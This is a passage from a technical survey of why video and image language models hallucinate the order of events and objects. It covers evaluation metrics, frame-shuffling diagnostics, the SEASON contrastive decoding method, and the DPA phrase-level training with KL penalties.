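Older measures for captions count the words or phrases a description shares with one written by a person. *Vript* (2024) points out that this is a poor way to check whether the objects and actions are right. Counting shared words also can't distinguish "She cracks the eggs and then stirs" from "She stirs and then cracks the eggs", because both sentences use the same words.

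A better method compares the events. Suppose a person describes the kitchen clip as five events: a woman cracks two eggs, stirs and leaves, then another woman comes in and washes the bowl. A model writes: "A woman stirs a bowl, cracks two eggs into it, adds flour and washes the bowl." The description can then receive three scores:

- Invention: one of the model's four events, adding flour, never happens, which gives 25%.
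- Omission: the model leaves out two of the five real events, the first woman's exit and the second woman's arrival, which gives 40%.
- Order: the three events that appear in both descriptions form three pairs, and one pair is in the wrong order, which gives 33%.

ARGUS applies the same general idea to 500 videos. The human descriptions are 477 words long and supply about 19 points of comparison per clip. One score covers false statements about a video's content or how its events relate in time, and another covers omissions. According to the *ARGUS* project page, most models omitted more than they invented, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest combined error. The score for false statements counts both invented events and events in the wrong order, so two models can get the same score by making different kinds of errors.

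*NOAH* (2025) uses a language model as judge and reports separate rates for hallucination and omission. It calculates each rate per event and also as the share of captions with at least one error. As with CHAIR, the rate per caption will tend to rise with the length of the description. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) proposes marking the exact words that are false instead of giving the whole caption one verdict. This would separate "adds flour" from the correct parts of the sentence, which is useful for training and measurement.

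As with still images, all of these scores depend on how complete the reference is, and usually on a judge that makes mistakes. Scores based on events can also miss continuity errors. In the example, washing the bowl counts as correct because someone does wash it, although the model describes two women as one. *SmartSight* (2025) adds that caption scores typically don't measure whether a method for reducing hallucination has made the model worse at understanding videos in other ways.

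Free descriptions also allow the shortcuts that paired questions were designed to block. Most cooking videos follow the usual order, so a model that recognises the ingredients and writes a typical recipe can get the order right without following the video. Researchers could check for this by playing each reversible clip forwards and backwards, having the model describe both versions, and giving credit only if both descriptions are right.

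## Why models lose track of time in a video

A model can lose the order of events at every stage between the recording and the answer. Sampling may skip the decisive moment, and encoding may discard motion. The language model may fail to detect the order of the frames, or it may have learned to answer from a single frame or from how such events usually unfold. To identify the cause, researchers remove, reverse or shuffle the frames and measure how far accuracy falls.

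Shuffling the frames is the most common of these tests. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) explains that it shows only whether a model gains from receiving the frames in their original order. A model that does just as well on shuffled frames may be ignoring order, or it may be inferring the order from what the frames show, since a half-melted ice cube comes after a whole one however the frames are arranged. It is also possible that the questions don't depend on order.

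### Frames that miss the decisive moment

Suppose a model receives 64 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, or one about every 9.4 seconds. An event that lasts two seconds, such as someone dropping a key into a drawer, has about a 21% chance (2/9.4) of appearing in a frame. If a question asks which of two such events came first, the chance that the frames show both is only about 4.5%, assuming the events' timings are independent.

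Events that leave a trace, such as a lamp that stays lit, are easier to catch. But if two of them happen within the same 9.4-second gap between frames, the frames don't show which came first. To catch every two-second event, the model would need a frame every two seconds, or 300 frames. At 49 tokens per frame, that is 14,700 visual tokens instead of 3,136.

*Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about very brief events, tests how much accuracy drops when models can't see those events. For 300 questions, its developers removed the frames showing the events needed for the answer. Accuracy fell by 15.0 points for Qwen3.6-27B (from 30.7% to 15.7%), 7.7 for an Intern model and 10.7 for a Gemma model. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy less, by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points respectively, but this test used all 1,000 questions, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

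Shuffling the frames also affects some types of questions more than others. Qwen3.6-27B did as well as before on questions that depend on whether an event is visible at all (28.9% and 29.6%), but its accuracy at counting events fell from 21.4% to 11.0%. Counting requires a model to tell one occurrence from the next, which is hard when the frames of both are mixed together.

Sampling can't explain most of the errors on this benchmark, since Qwen3.6-27B got more than two thirds of the questions wrong with no frames removed. Missing frames also don't have to lead to false claims, since the best models on EvOrderBench usually answered "unclear" when the frames didn't show the order.

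### Motion lost in encoding and compression

If the encoder processes each frame separately, the language model has to work out the motion itself, and compression can make this harder. In the extreme case, averaging two frames produces the same tokens for a door opening as for a door closing, because (closed + open)/2 equals (open + closed)/2. A projector with learned weights can avoid this by weighting the frames differently, since 0.7 × closed + 0.3 × open differs from 0.7 × open + 0.3 × closed. The comparison of projectors in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* is consistent with compression making order harder to recover, since projectors that left the time dimension uncompressed preserved the order better.

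*ORDO* (2026) uses linear probes to test whether the models represent motion internally. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the property is easy to read from those vectors. The probes had to distinguish accelerating from decelerating movement in 164 clips from TOMATO, a benchmark for temporal reasoning. They were right for 84% and 80% of the clips with video tokens from two Qwen models, but for at most 61% with those from Molmo2-8B. The Qwen models merge pairs of frames at the input, while Molmo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, encodes each frame separately.

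This is consistent with separate encoding losing motion, but the models also differ in their training data and language models. The probes used pooled vectors, so they may have missed details that Molmo2 stores in single patches. In the same paper, shuffling that kept the two frames of each pair together gave only 1.4 to 1.5 points higher accuracy on TOMATO than shuffling all the frames. Motion within a pair therefore contributes little, which makes the merging of pairs a less likely explanation. To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with separate and once with joint encoding.

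### Position codes

In the language model, position codes mark where each visual token belongs. Most current models use rotary position embedding, which rotates a token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position number. For two tokens at positions m and n, the strength of attention depends on the difference between their angles, (m − n) × θ, where θ is a fixed rotation per position. Qwen2.5-VL gives each visual token separate position numbers for time, height and width.

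The causal mask is the model's second source of information about order. It lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so information can pass from the first three frames to the fourth, but never from a later frame to an earlier one.

Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, set the two sources against each other. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B eight frames per video, which the model merges into four, and asked it questions about actions, speed, direction and order from the benchmark TempCompass. They then measured how much each change to the input lowered the probability of the correct answer:

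- When they reversed the time numbers and left the frames in sequence, the probability fell by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the question format.
- When they reversed the frames and let each keep its original number, it fell by up to 15.5 points.

Qwen2.5-VL therefore works out temporal order mainly from the sequence in which the tokens arrive. Shi and colleagues traced how this happens by blocking attention at different layers. Blocking attention between frames reduced performance most around layer 10, by 4 to 6 points. Blocking it from the question to the frames had the largest effect around layer 15. So the model first combines information across frames and then passes the result to the question tokens. The last frame gathers most of the information needed for the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the answer's probability fell by more than 8 points when the question could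 attend only to the first frame, but typically by less than 2 when it could attend only to the last. Deleting all the visual tokens from layer 20 on had almost no effect on accuracy.

The 15.5-point drop is fairly small. When a question asks whether a door opens or closes, reversing the frames makes the original answer wrong, so a model that followed the frames closely should change its answer nearly every time. Some TempCompass questions have the same answer in both directions, so the average doesn't show how often the model missed the reversal. The small drop still suggests that the model tracked order poorly, even with only four merged frames to distinguish.

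The same manipulation had the opposite result in Molmo2. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), the model received a video backwards, with position numbers that marked the original order. It reported the events as they happen in the forward version, with nearly its normal accuracy. Molmo2 thus relies on the position numbers more than the sequence of frames, while Qwen2.5-VL does the reverse. Weak position codes are not a general explanation for temporal hallucination. They need not cause errors in Qwen2.5-VL either, because it can use the causal mask instead, although a test with four merged frames is weak evidence about videos with hundreds.

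Timestamps written as text matter only for some questions. According to *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, reversing them greatly affects results on questions that a model can answer only when timestamps are present, but has almost no effect on the rest.

### Training on questions that one frame answers

A model learns to use the order of frames only if the order helps it predict the training answers. A question like "What is the man holding?" doesn't require the order, and many questions that look temporal barely require it. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested three open models on eight video benchmarks, with 16 frames in forward, reversed and shuffled order. Accuracy clearly depended on the order on TVBench, TempCompass and Vinoground, but hardly changed on VITATECS. These benchmarks are tests, not training sets, but they show how easily people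 write questions about videos that don't require the order of the frames.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) also found that frame order made little difference to vision-language models, in a task where it might be expected to matter. Shuffling the frames of short clips slightly raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score on one data set, from 0.245 to 0.251, and Qwen3-VL's score on another, from 0.551 to 0.554. The scores of specialised video models without a language model fell sharply. The paper overstates these results in calling them definitive evidence that vision-language models treat a video as an unordered bag of frames. A model may not need frame order to recognise an emotion, since a smile is visible in a single frame. The specialised models had presumably learned only from ordered clips, so shuffling may have lowered their scores whether or not the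 order carried useful information.

The best evidence that training questions matter comes from *ORDO*, which trains models on questions whose answers depend on frame order and leaves the vision encoder unchanged. Shuffling or reversing the frames in TOMATO lowered the models' accuracy by about 9 points before this training and by 24 to 30 points afterwards. On the shuffled or reversed frames, the trained models scored within 2.3 points of the original models. Training had therefore raised accuracy on ordered frames by roughly 15 to 20 points, and nearly all of this gain depended on the order.

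So the original models were capable of learning to use frame order but hadn't been trained to. This doesn't prove that ordinary questions taught them to ignore order, because they may never have learned to use it. To test this, researchers could take a model that already uses order, train it on questions that can be answered from a single frame, and see whether it becomes less sensitive to shuffling.

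### The usual order of events

The language prior can supply the usual order of events, such as washing a plate before drying it, without any information from the frames. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that LLaVA-OneVision, at both 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, remains accurate on existing video benchmarks when the frames are shuffled. The paper offers the hypothesis that models often recognise a common scenario from isolated frames and infer the rest. Shuffling can't confirm this, because a model that reads the answer off one frame would do equally well.

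A better test uses a video in which events happen in an unexpected order. Suppose someone joins two clips so that a plate is dried first and then washed. A model that relies on the usual order will still answer that the washing came first, while a model that follows the frames will answer that the drying did. If someone then shuffles the frames, the first model will keep its answer and the second will have to guess.

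On EvOrderBench, expectations about which named action usually comes first did not explain the unsupported answers. But many of the benchmark's pairs, such as opening a notebook and turning on a lamp, have no usual order, so the result may not apply to recipes or repairs, where steps often follow a set order.

### Swapped images at different positions

How well a model detects a wrong order can also depend on where in the sequence the mistake is. *Order Matters* (Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues, August 2026) asked models to choose between two versions of an illustrated recipe, one correct and one with two neighbouring images swapped. The models also received the steps in writing. The table shows the share of correct choices, averaged over seven ways of arranging the prompt. Guessing gives about 50%.

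| Swapped images | Recipes | LLaVA-OneVision-7B (%) | LLaVA-Critic-7B (%) | Gemma 4 31B (%) | Qwen3.6-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 45 | 42 | 92 | 54 |
| 2 and 3 | 100 | 49 | 41 | 77 | 52 |
| 3 and 4 | 90 | 49 | 46 | 69 | 54 |
| 4 and 5 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 72 | 49 |
| 5 and 6 | 20 | 54 | 43 | 58 | 47 |

The two 7B models stay close to chance, although LLaVA-OneVision does slightly better on late swaps. Gemma is very good at detecting swaps at the start, but its accuracy is about a third lower for swaps at the end. Ianaro and colleagues describe the pattern as unchanged in the larger model, but Gemma's pattern is the reverse of LLaVA-OneVision's.

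Sequence length changes from row to row along with the position of the swap. Images 5 and 6 can be swapped only in a recipe with six images, so late swaps come from longer sequences, which may be harder wherever the swap occurs. Only 20 recipes have six images. Comparing early and late swaps within those 20 would show how much of Gemma's decline is due to position.

Gemma gets worse at judging order towards the end of a sequence, but it still processes the later images. When the researchers replaced one image with a picture from another recipe, Gemma chose correctly 99% of the time if the replacement came first and 95% of the time if it came sixth.

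The paper attributes the variation in scores with position to the causal mask and rotary position embedding, which in theory favour the beginning and the most recent part of a sequence. It acknowledges that this explanation rests on earlier literature and cites the larger models' results as empirical support. However, variation with position doesn't establish its cause. Models with broadly similar attention mechanisms show opposite trends, which suggests that training also plays a part.

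Fixed answering habits also cause errors. In the full set of recipe comparisons, Qwen3.6-27B got exactly 294 out of 600 right under each of four prompt arrangements, which suggests that it always picked the same letter. In another test, the models had to put ten sets of four unlabelled historical pictures in chronological order. A random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of being right for each set. Gemma got seven sets right, Qwen three, LLaVA-Critic one and LLaVA-OneVision none. LLaVA-Critic answered D-C-B-A for eight of the sets, whatever they showed.

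### SEASON: subtracting a video without change

Contrastive decoding, which subtracts what a model predicts when given a spoiled copy of an image, has also been applied to video. *SEASON* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses two spoiled copies of the video. One has random noise, as in the method for still images, and the other is "temporally homogenised", meaning its frames have been made more alike.

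To homogenise a video, they first run it through the vision encoder as usual and record the average over all frames at each layer. They then run it through again and mix this average into every frame after every layer:

new features of a frame = (1 − β) × its own features + β × average features of all frames

Suppose one feature measures how far a door is open, with a value of 0 in the first frame and 1 in the last, and an average of 0.5. With β at one third, the values become 0.17 and 0.83. The difference between the frames shrinks by a third, and it shrinks again at each layer, although the layer's own processing may restore some of the difference. Features of the wall beside the door hardly change, because the wall looks the same in every frame. The model can therefore still detect the door and the room but gets little evidence of movement.

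The next step decides how much weight each copy gets. Before the model writes a token, the method looks at how the previous token spreads its attention over the frames, once with the original video and once with each copy. It measures the two shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. If D_S is the shift caused by noise and D_T the shift caused by homogenising, the weights are

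w_S = D_S / (D_S + D_T) and w_T = D_T / (D_S + D_T).

The idea is that words about time depend on differences between frames, so homogenising should disturb the attention more when such a word is due. The score of each candidate for the next token is then

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the original − α × [ w_S × score with noise + w_T × score with homogenised frames ].

Suppose the door opens, but the model gives "closes" a score of 2.0 and "opens" 1.9. With noise, the scores fall to 1.5 and 1.3. With homogenised frames, they fall to 1.8 and 1.0, because the score for "opens" depended on the movement and the score for "closes" mostly on expectation. If D_S is 0.02 and D_T is 0.06, the weights are 0.25 for the noisy scores and 0.75 for the homogenised ones. With α at 1, "closes" gets 4.0 − (0.375 + 1.35), or about 2.3, and "opens" gets 3.8 − (0.325 + 0.75), or about 2.7, so the model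 now writes "opens".

Wu and colleagues tested this on three open models with eight frames per video. They chose α and β for each benchmark from two settings, which may inflate the results slightly. The table gives the scores before and after.

| Test | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VidHalluc, order of two actions | 53.0 → 77.5 | 59.0 → 77.7 | 38.0 → 50.3 |
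| VidHalluc, scene changes | 63.7 → 60.3 | 74.9 → 71.9 | 51.2 → 49.9 |
| VideoHallucer, temporal questions | 52.5 → 55.5 | 46.5 → 49.5 | 61.5 → 62.0 |
| TempCompass | 68.3 → 69.3 | 72.9 → 73.7 | 69.7 → 71.1 |
| TVBench | 42.8 → 43.0 | 46.7 → 47.7 | 45.2 → 46.4 |

The gains in the first row, 24.5, 18.7 and 12.3 points, are very large for a method that changes only the decoding. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision gained 8.7 points, from 67.3% to 76.0%. But with this method, the two models that the researchers timed took about 40% longer to answer these questions.

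The other rows show nothing like this. On TVBench, where shuffling the frames clearly lowers accuracy, the gains are 0.2 to 1.2 points, and scores for scene changes fall in all three models. If the method had made the models much better at following events, the gains on TVBench and TempCompass should have been larger.

The researchers also tried subtracting other copies of the video, and these results cast doubt on the role of time even within the first row:

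| What the method subtracts | LLaVA-OneVision-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.0 | 59.0 |
| Shuffled frames | 52.3 | 68.5 |
| Reversed frames | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| Average of the frames | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| Noisy frames | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Homogenised frames | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| Noisy and homogenised frames (SEASON) | 77.5 | 77.7 |

Plain noise, which has nothing to do with time, accounts for 22.7 of the 24.5 points gained by LLaVA-OneVision and 18.0 of the 18.7 gained by Qwen2.5-VL. Homogenised frames alone add another 2.0 and 2.3 points. On 600 questions, that is 12 to 14 more correct answers, which could be chance. Shuffled and reversed copies change only the order of the frames, so they should help most if the errors came from ignoring order, but they help least.

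The design of the ordering questions may explain why the gains are so large. Nearly half of the errors that Li and colleagues found on these questions were answers that named only one action. If subtracting a spoiled copy makes a model more likely to name both actions, its score can rise a lot even if the model is no better at telling which came first. Counting the one-action answers with and without SEASON would test this.

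Homogenised frames worked better than noise on VideoHallucer's temporal questions. Noise alone lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 46.5% to 42.0%, homogenised frames alone raised it to 47.0%, and the two together raised it to 49.5%. These results are better evidence of an effect specific to time than the 24.5-point difference on VidHalluc, though the effect is much smaller.

In one of the paper's examples, a street fills first with people and then with vehicles, but LLaVA-OneVision's caption describes both as happening at once. With SEASON, the caption describes pedestrians crossing and cars occasionally passing through. This removes the false claim but still doesn't give the order.

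### Information that the model holds but does not use

Contrastive decoding reweights scores that the same network has computed from the same frames, so it adds no knowledge to the model. If it corrects an answer because the right answer depended more on the intact video, the model must already have extracted some evidence for that answer from the video but given it too little weight. The gains on VidHalluc don't show that this happens for the order of events, because they could also come from a change in how many actions the model lists.

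The probes in *ORDO* provide more direct evidence. Before any training on order, they could identify from the video tokens of the two Qwen models whether a movement was speeding up or slowing down in 84% and 80% of the clips. Training raised this only to 87% and 85%. It had a larger effect at the last token, from which the model produces its answer. After training, probes could read the property there through the final layers with 85% and 80% accuracy, and the models chose correctly in 90% and 84% of cases. The paper concludes that training mostly made existing information available where the answer is formed.

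A probe is trained to find the property, so its success doesn't mean the language model could have used the information as easily. The result also covers only one kind of motion in two related models. In Molmo2-8B, the probes reached at most 61% on the video tokens and 66% on the last token, so a change in decoding could recover much less. If a two-second event falls between two sampled frames of the ten-minute video and leaves no trace, no change in decoding can recover it.

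## Penalising drift from the original model token by token

Further training can change the scores that a model computes, which contrastive decoding cannot, but it can also damage abilities unrelated to hallucination. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this damage with a method called DPA, which combines a loss on individual false phrases with a token-wise KL penalty against a frozen copy of the model. They call the trained models HALVA.

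DPA trains only small add-on matrices in the language model and leaves the vision encoder and the projector unchanged, so it can't recover detail that the encoder loses. Training takes little compute. One pass over about 21,500 examples took 1.5 hours for a 7B model on four GPUs, and 3 hours for a 13B model.

### Altering correct responses phrase by phrase

The images come from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 photographs, each with written descriptions of many of its regions. Google's Gemini Vision Pro receives an image, its region descriptions and an instruction such as "Describe the image concisely", and writes a correct response. Gemini then rewrites the response with false details, keeping the overall structure. For the photograph of the dog, "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa" might become "A black cat is asleep on a rug".

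The false details come from three procedures:

- For about 9,000 responses, Gemini picks each replacement from a list of things that often appear together with the true object.
- For about 11,000, it chooses its own replacement of a similar type, such as one animal for another.
- For about 1,500 yes-or-no questions, a program simply flips the answer.

An altered response contains 8.1 false details on average, and the whole set has 28,000 different pairs of phrases.

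Gemini doesn't receive the image when it writes the false version, so it can't check that the objects it substitutes are missing from the picture. One published example changes "man" to "person" and "slope" to "hill" in a sentence about a snowboarder. The new sentence is still true, but the training treats both replacements as hallucinations. Sarkar and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

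### The loss on each pair of phrases

For each altered phrase, the loss compares the probability of the correct version with that of the false one:

phrase loss = −log [ P(correct phrase) / ( P(correct phrase) + P(hallucinated phrase) ) ]

The probability of a phrase, like that of a whole answer, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The loss for a response is the average over all its pairs.

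Suppose the model gives the correct phrase a probability of 0.2 and the hallucinated one 0.3. The loss is −log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1, the loss falls to −log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.22.

The formula equals −log σ( log P(correct phrase) − log P(hallucinated phrase) ), which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference model, computed only over the words of the phrase. For "brown dog" and "black dog", DPA therefore compares only "brown" with "black".

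The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Values of 0.04 and 0.01 give the same loss of 0.22, so the loss can fall while both phrases become less likely and a third phrase takes their place. This part of the objective also does nothing to keep the rest of the model's language from changing.

The two phrases in a pair also follow different text, except at the first alteration. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of "A young man in a white shirt" and "A young woman in a black dress", where the probability of "white shirt" depends on "A young man in a" and that of "black dress" on "A young woman in a". With about eight alterations per response, most false phrases follow other false phrases. Training on these may teach a model not to build on an earlier mistake, but it gives less direct practice in choosing the right word after correct text.

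### The penalty against the frozen copy

The second part of the objective compares the model with its frozen copy on a separate set of reference texts. For LLaVA-1.5, these are a random subset of the instruction data on which the model originally trained, according to the code page that Sarkar and colleagues published. A coefficient α sets the weight of the penalty:

total loss = phrase loss + α × KL penalty

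The printed equation for the penalty isn't a KL divergence, because it uses only the token that comes next in the reference text. In the earlier example with "sofa", "bed" and "rug", the true divergence was 0.085 nats, but the printed equation gives 0.236 if the next word is "sofa" and −0.069 if it is "rug". If the new model raised the probability of "sofa" to nearly 1, the equation would give about −0.25 for that word, so the penalty would reward the model for moving away from its frozen copy.

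The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix does calculate a KL divergence. It multiplies the frozen model's probability by the log ratio for every token in the vocabulary, then adds up the results. It divides the sum by the number of examples in the batch but not by their length, so longer reference texts count for more. For the same reason, α is not comparable with the β in GRPO, where the objective averages over tokens.

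### Forward and reverse KL

DPA uses forward KL, which weights each log ratio by the reference model's probability. Reinforcement learning usually uses reverse KL, which weights it by the new model's probability. Suppose the reference model gives "sofa" 0.60, "couch" 0.39 and "rug" 0.01. The table compares two ways training might change these probabilities.

| Model | sofa | couch | rug | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
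|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| New model that drops "couch" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| New model that promotes "rug" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.18 |

Forward KL mainly penalises a model for giving low probability to tokens that were likely under the original model, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for favouring tokens that were unlikely.

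Reverse KL suits reinforcement learning because the rollouts come from the new model, so averaging the log ratio over them estimates the reverse KL. Sarkar and colleagues say they chose forward KL because DPA has no rollouts. This reason is weak, because both models output a full set of probabilities at every position of a fixed text, and a program can calculate either direction from those. Their other reason is better. Reverse KL penalises a model little for abandoning alternatives such as "couch", which can make its language less varied. The paper doesn't compare the two directions experimentally.

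The direction of the KL penalty also affects how easily a model learns correct words that it hardly ever used before. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that reverse KL makes such responses almost impossible to learn. If training raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the reverse KL penalty is about 2.8 nats and the forward KL penalty is about 0.7. As the word's starting probability approaches zero, the reverse penalty grows without limit, while the forward penalty stays near 0.7.

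Forward KL is worse than reverse KL for removing a false word that the model strongly expects. If the second word in the table were "cat" instead of "couch", and the picture showed no cat, dropping the word would be a correction, but forward KL would penalise it by 1.13 nats and reverse KL by only 0.44. DPA reduces this conflict by measuring the penalty on other texts, but the same weights produce the predictions on both sets of texts.

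### Choosing the coefficient

A larger α keeps the model closer to its frozen copy. When Sarkar and colleagues set it to 0.01, the model moved far from its starting point. They settled on 0.4 for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5. In a more detailed comparison, the best range was 0.3 to 0.4 for the 7B model and 0.4 to 0.6 for the 13B model. Above 0.4, the 7B model behaved much like the original.

Too small a penalty can damage the model's language. With a penalty of 0.01, a one-sentence caption of a painting turned into an endless repetition of a white house with a pink house. In another caption, the model left out a man's tie and a girl's dress, which it had mentioned at 0.4. These two selected examples don't show how often such failures occur.

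The detailed comparison used MME-Hall, a set of questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects, with a maximum score of 800. Because the paper also reports improvements on MME-Hall, its gains on that test may be slightly inflated.

POPE scores are higher at a very different setting. With the default coefficients, the F1 score fell from 85.9% to 84.8% for the 7B model and from 85.9% to 84.9% for the 13B model. With α at 0.005, it rose to 87.1% and 87.9%. The captions broke down at twice this value, so a model tuned for one-word answers may be unusable for descriptions. Part of the drop at the default setting may also come from errors in POPE's labels. DPA makes models less likely to answer "yes", which lowers their scores on the questions that Neuhaus and Hein found wrongly labelled "yes".

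### Results on LLaVA-1.5 and VILA-1.5

Sarkar and colleagues compare HALVA with two other ways of training the same 7B model. HA-DPO, from 2023, applies DPO to pairs of complete responses. EOS, from 2024, is named after the end-of-sequence token that a model produces to stop writing, and it leads to clearly shorter captions. The last column shows TextVQA, a general test with questions about text in images.

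| Model | CHAIR_i (%) | CHAIR_s (%) | Average length | AMBER coverage (%) | AMBER yes-or-no F1 (%) | MME-Hall | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.4 | 50.0 | 100.6 | 51.0 | 74.7 | 648.3 | 58.3 |
| with HA-DPO | 11.0 | 38.2 | 91.0 | 49.8 | 78.1 | 618.3 | 56.7 |
| with EOS | 12.3 | 40.2 | 79.7 | 49.1 | 75.6 | 606.7 | 55.2 |
| with DPA | 11.7 | 41.4 | 92.2 | 53.0 | 83.4 | 665.0 | 58.2 |
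| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13.0 | 47.2 | 100.9 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 643.3 | 61.2 |
| with DPA | 12.8 | 45.4 | 98.0 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 675.0 | 61.2 |
| VILA-1.5-13B | 9.2 | 33.0 | 183.4 | 63.3 | 82.2 | 688.3 | 65.0 |
| with DPA | 8.4 | 30.0 | 182.6 | 63.9 | 87.9 | 691.7 | 64.8 |

For the 7B model, DPA clearly reduces invented objects in captions. HA-DPO reduces them slightly more, but the resulting model mentions fewer real objects and does worse on TextVQA. The paper's claim that DPA keeps captions as long as before holds for the two larger models, but the 7B model's captions became 8% shorter, nearly as short as with HA-DPO.

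At 13B, the effect on LLaVA-1.5's captions almost disappears: CHAIR_s falls from 47.2% to 45.4%, a difference of nine captions out of 500. In Sarkar and colleagues' tests, the 7B model's gains on CHAIR and both parts of AMBER are statistically significant, but for the two 13B models only the gains on AMBER's yes-or-no questions are.

The differences on MME-Hall are not significant either, except for the drop in score with EOS, which is barely significant. They also have little to do with invented objects, since LLaVA-1.5-7B and all three trained versions score 190 out of 200 on the existence questions. HA-DPO loses points mainly on counting, where its score falls from 155.0 to 133.3, and on colour. HALVA gains most on counting, where its score rises to 165.0.

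The large gains on AMBER's yes-or-no questions seem to depend on a small part of the training data. The 7B model's F1 was 83.4% when the training data included the 1,500 yes-or-no examples, but 74.1%, no better than before training, when it didn't. However, a run with no yes-or-no examples and only half of the data from the second procedure reached 79.8%, so the scores may vary a lot from one run to the next. On HallusionBench, the preference for "yes" fell by almost half in both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, so DPA may have corrected a habit of answering "yes" more than it improved the model's use of the image.

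Sarkar and colleagues trained HA-DPO on the altered responses to test whether those responses alone explain the results. HA-DPO's CHAIR_i was 14.6%, against 11.7% for DPA on the same data, and its MME-Hall score was 631.7. The training objective therefore matters as well as the data. But DPA differs from HA-DPO in both the phrase loss and the penalty, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Adding the same penalty to HA-DPO would have helped to separate them.

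These base models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have replicated DPA on a newer image model. Recent papers on hallucination often still use the old test models. *HII-DPO* (2026), for instance, uses LLaVA-1.5 and reports hallucination rates up to 92% lower than the original 7B model's, with small losses on some general tests. Sarkar and Etemad have applied the same combination of a local loss and a token-wise penalty to newer video models in their method RRPO.

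### Errors that the penalty preserves

The KL penalty is lowest when the new model matches the old one exactly, including its mistakes, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a word is true.

A simplified calculation shows when this matters. Suppose the original model gives the correct word a probability of 0.2, a false word 0.3 and all other words together 0.5. If only the penalty applies at this position, the best solution is to leave everything as it is, and the false word stays ahead. If the phrase loss applies too, minimising the total loss gives

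correct word's share of the two = (1 + 0.2α) / (1 + 0.5α).

With α at 0.4, the share is 0.9, so the correct word gets 0.45 and the false one 0.05. The false word would stay more likely than the correct one only if α were above 10. A penalty of ordinary strength therefore doesn't prevent DPA from correcting errors that the phrase loss targets, but it is a problem for errors that the phrase loss doesn't target.

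Many errors may fall into this group, because Gemini invents the false phrases. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, the correct word "cushion" 0.3 and "teapot" 0.01. If the altered response says "teapot", the phrase loss is only −log(0.3/0.31), or about 0.03. This is close to the minimum of zero, although the model will still usually write "cat".

Yang and colleagues raise this objection against HALVA and similar methods, which they call "hallucination injection". They conclude that a model is unlikely to benefit from errors it didn't make itself. That is too strong, since the 7B model did improve. Words that often appear with the true object are plausible mistakes, and changing the shared weights can also affect phrases outside the training data. The objection fits the 13B model better, because its captions hardly changed. Sorting the remaining hallucinations by whether the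 false object appeared in the training pairs would help test it. If the penalty preserves untargeted errors, most of the remaining ones should involve objects that never appeared there.

A comparison of reference texts gives some indirect support. When Sarkar and colleagues computed the penalty on the correct responses from the new training pairs, the 7B model's CHAIR_s fell only to 47.4%, compared with 41.4% for the usual reference texts. On those responses, the penalty keeps probabilities near their old values at the same positions where the phrase loss is meant to change them. The MME-Hall score was slightly better, though (668.3 against 665.0).

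Using a better model as the reference didn't help. When Sarkar and colleagues held the 7B model close to LLaVA-1.5-13B instead of its own frozen copy, its CHAIR_s was 45.2%, and its MME-Hall score fell to 640.0, below that of the untrained model. They leave other kinds of hallucination, such as those from relying too much on language, to future work.

Training can target more of a model's real errors when they are collected from the model itself. Yang and colleagues have LLaVA-1.5 answer questions and GPT-4V correct the hallucinated sentences with as few changes as possible. They first train the model on the corrected and the human-made answers, then use the result as the reference model for DPO. The corrections are then no longer improbable under the reference model, so the KL constraint blocks them less. They report lower hallucination rates with 4,800 examples than an earlier method achieved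 with 16,000.

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sample several answers from the current model, use a trained classifier to label each as hallucinated or not, and repeat this after every round of training. They skip questions whose answers are all good or all bad. On MMHal-Bench, this cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate by 50.8%, while HALVA's rate was still 54% after training. The two papers' test conditions may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that where the training errors come from matters more than the form of the penalty.

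Yu and colleagues also argue from the theoretical ideal result of DPO, which is the reference model's distribution multiplied by a factor that rises with the reward. If the factor is limited to 1,000, a response with a probability of one in a billion can rise only to about one in a million. They further claim that a dominant hallucination stays dominant after training on text from other sources, but their formal result excludes the word in the training pair. If that word is correct, it is the most likely to overtake the error.

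### Token-level DPO and uneven penalties

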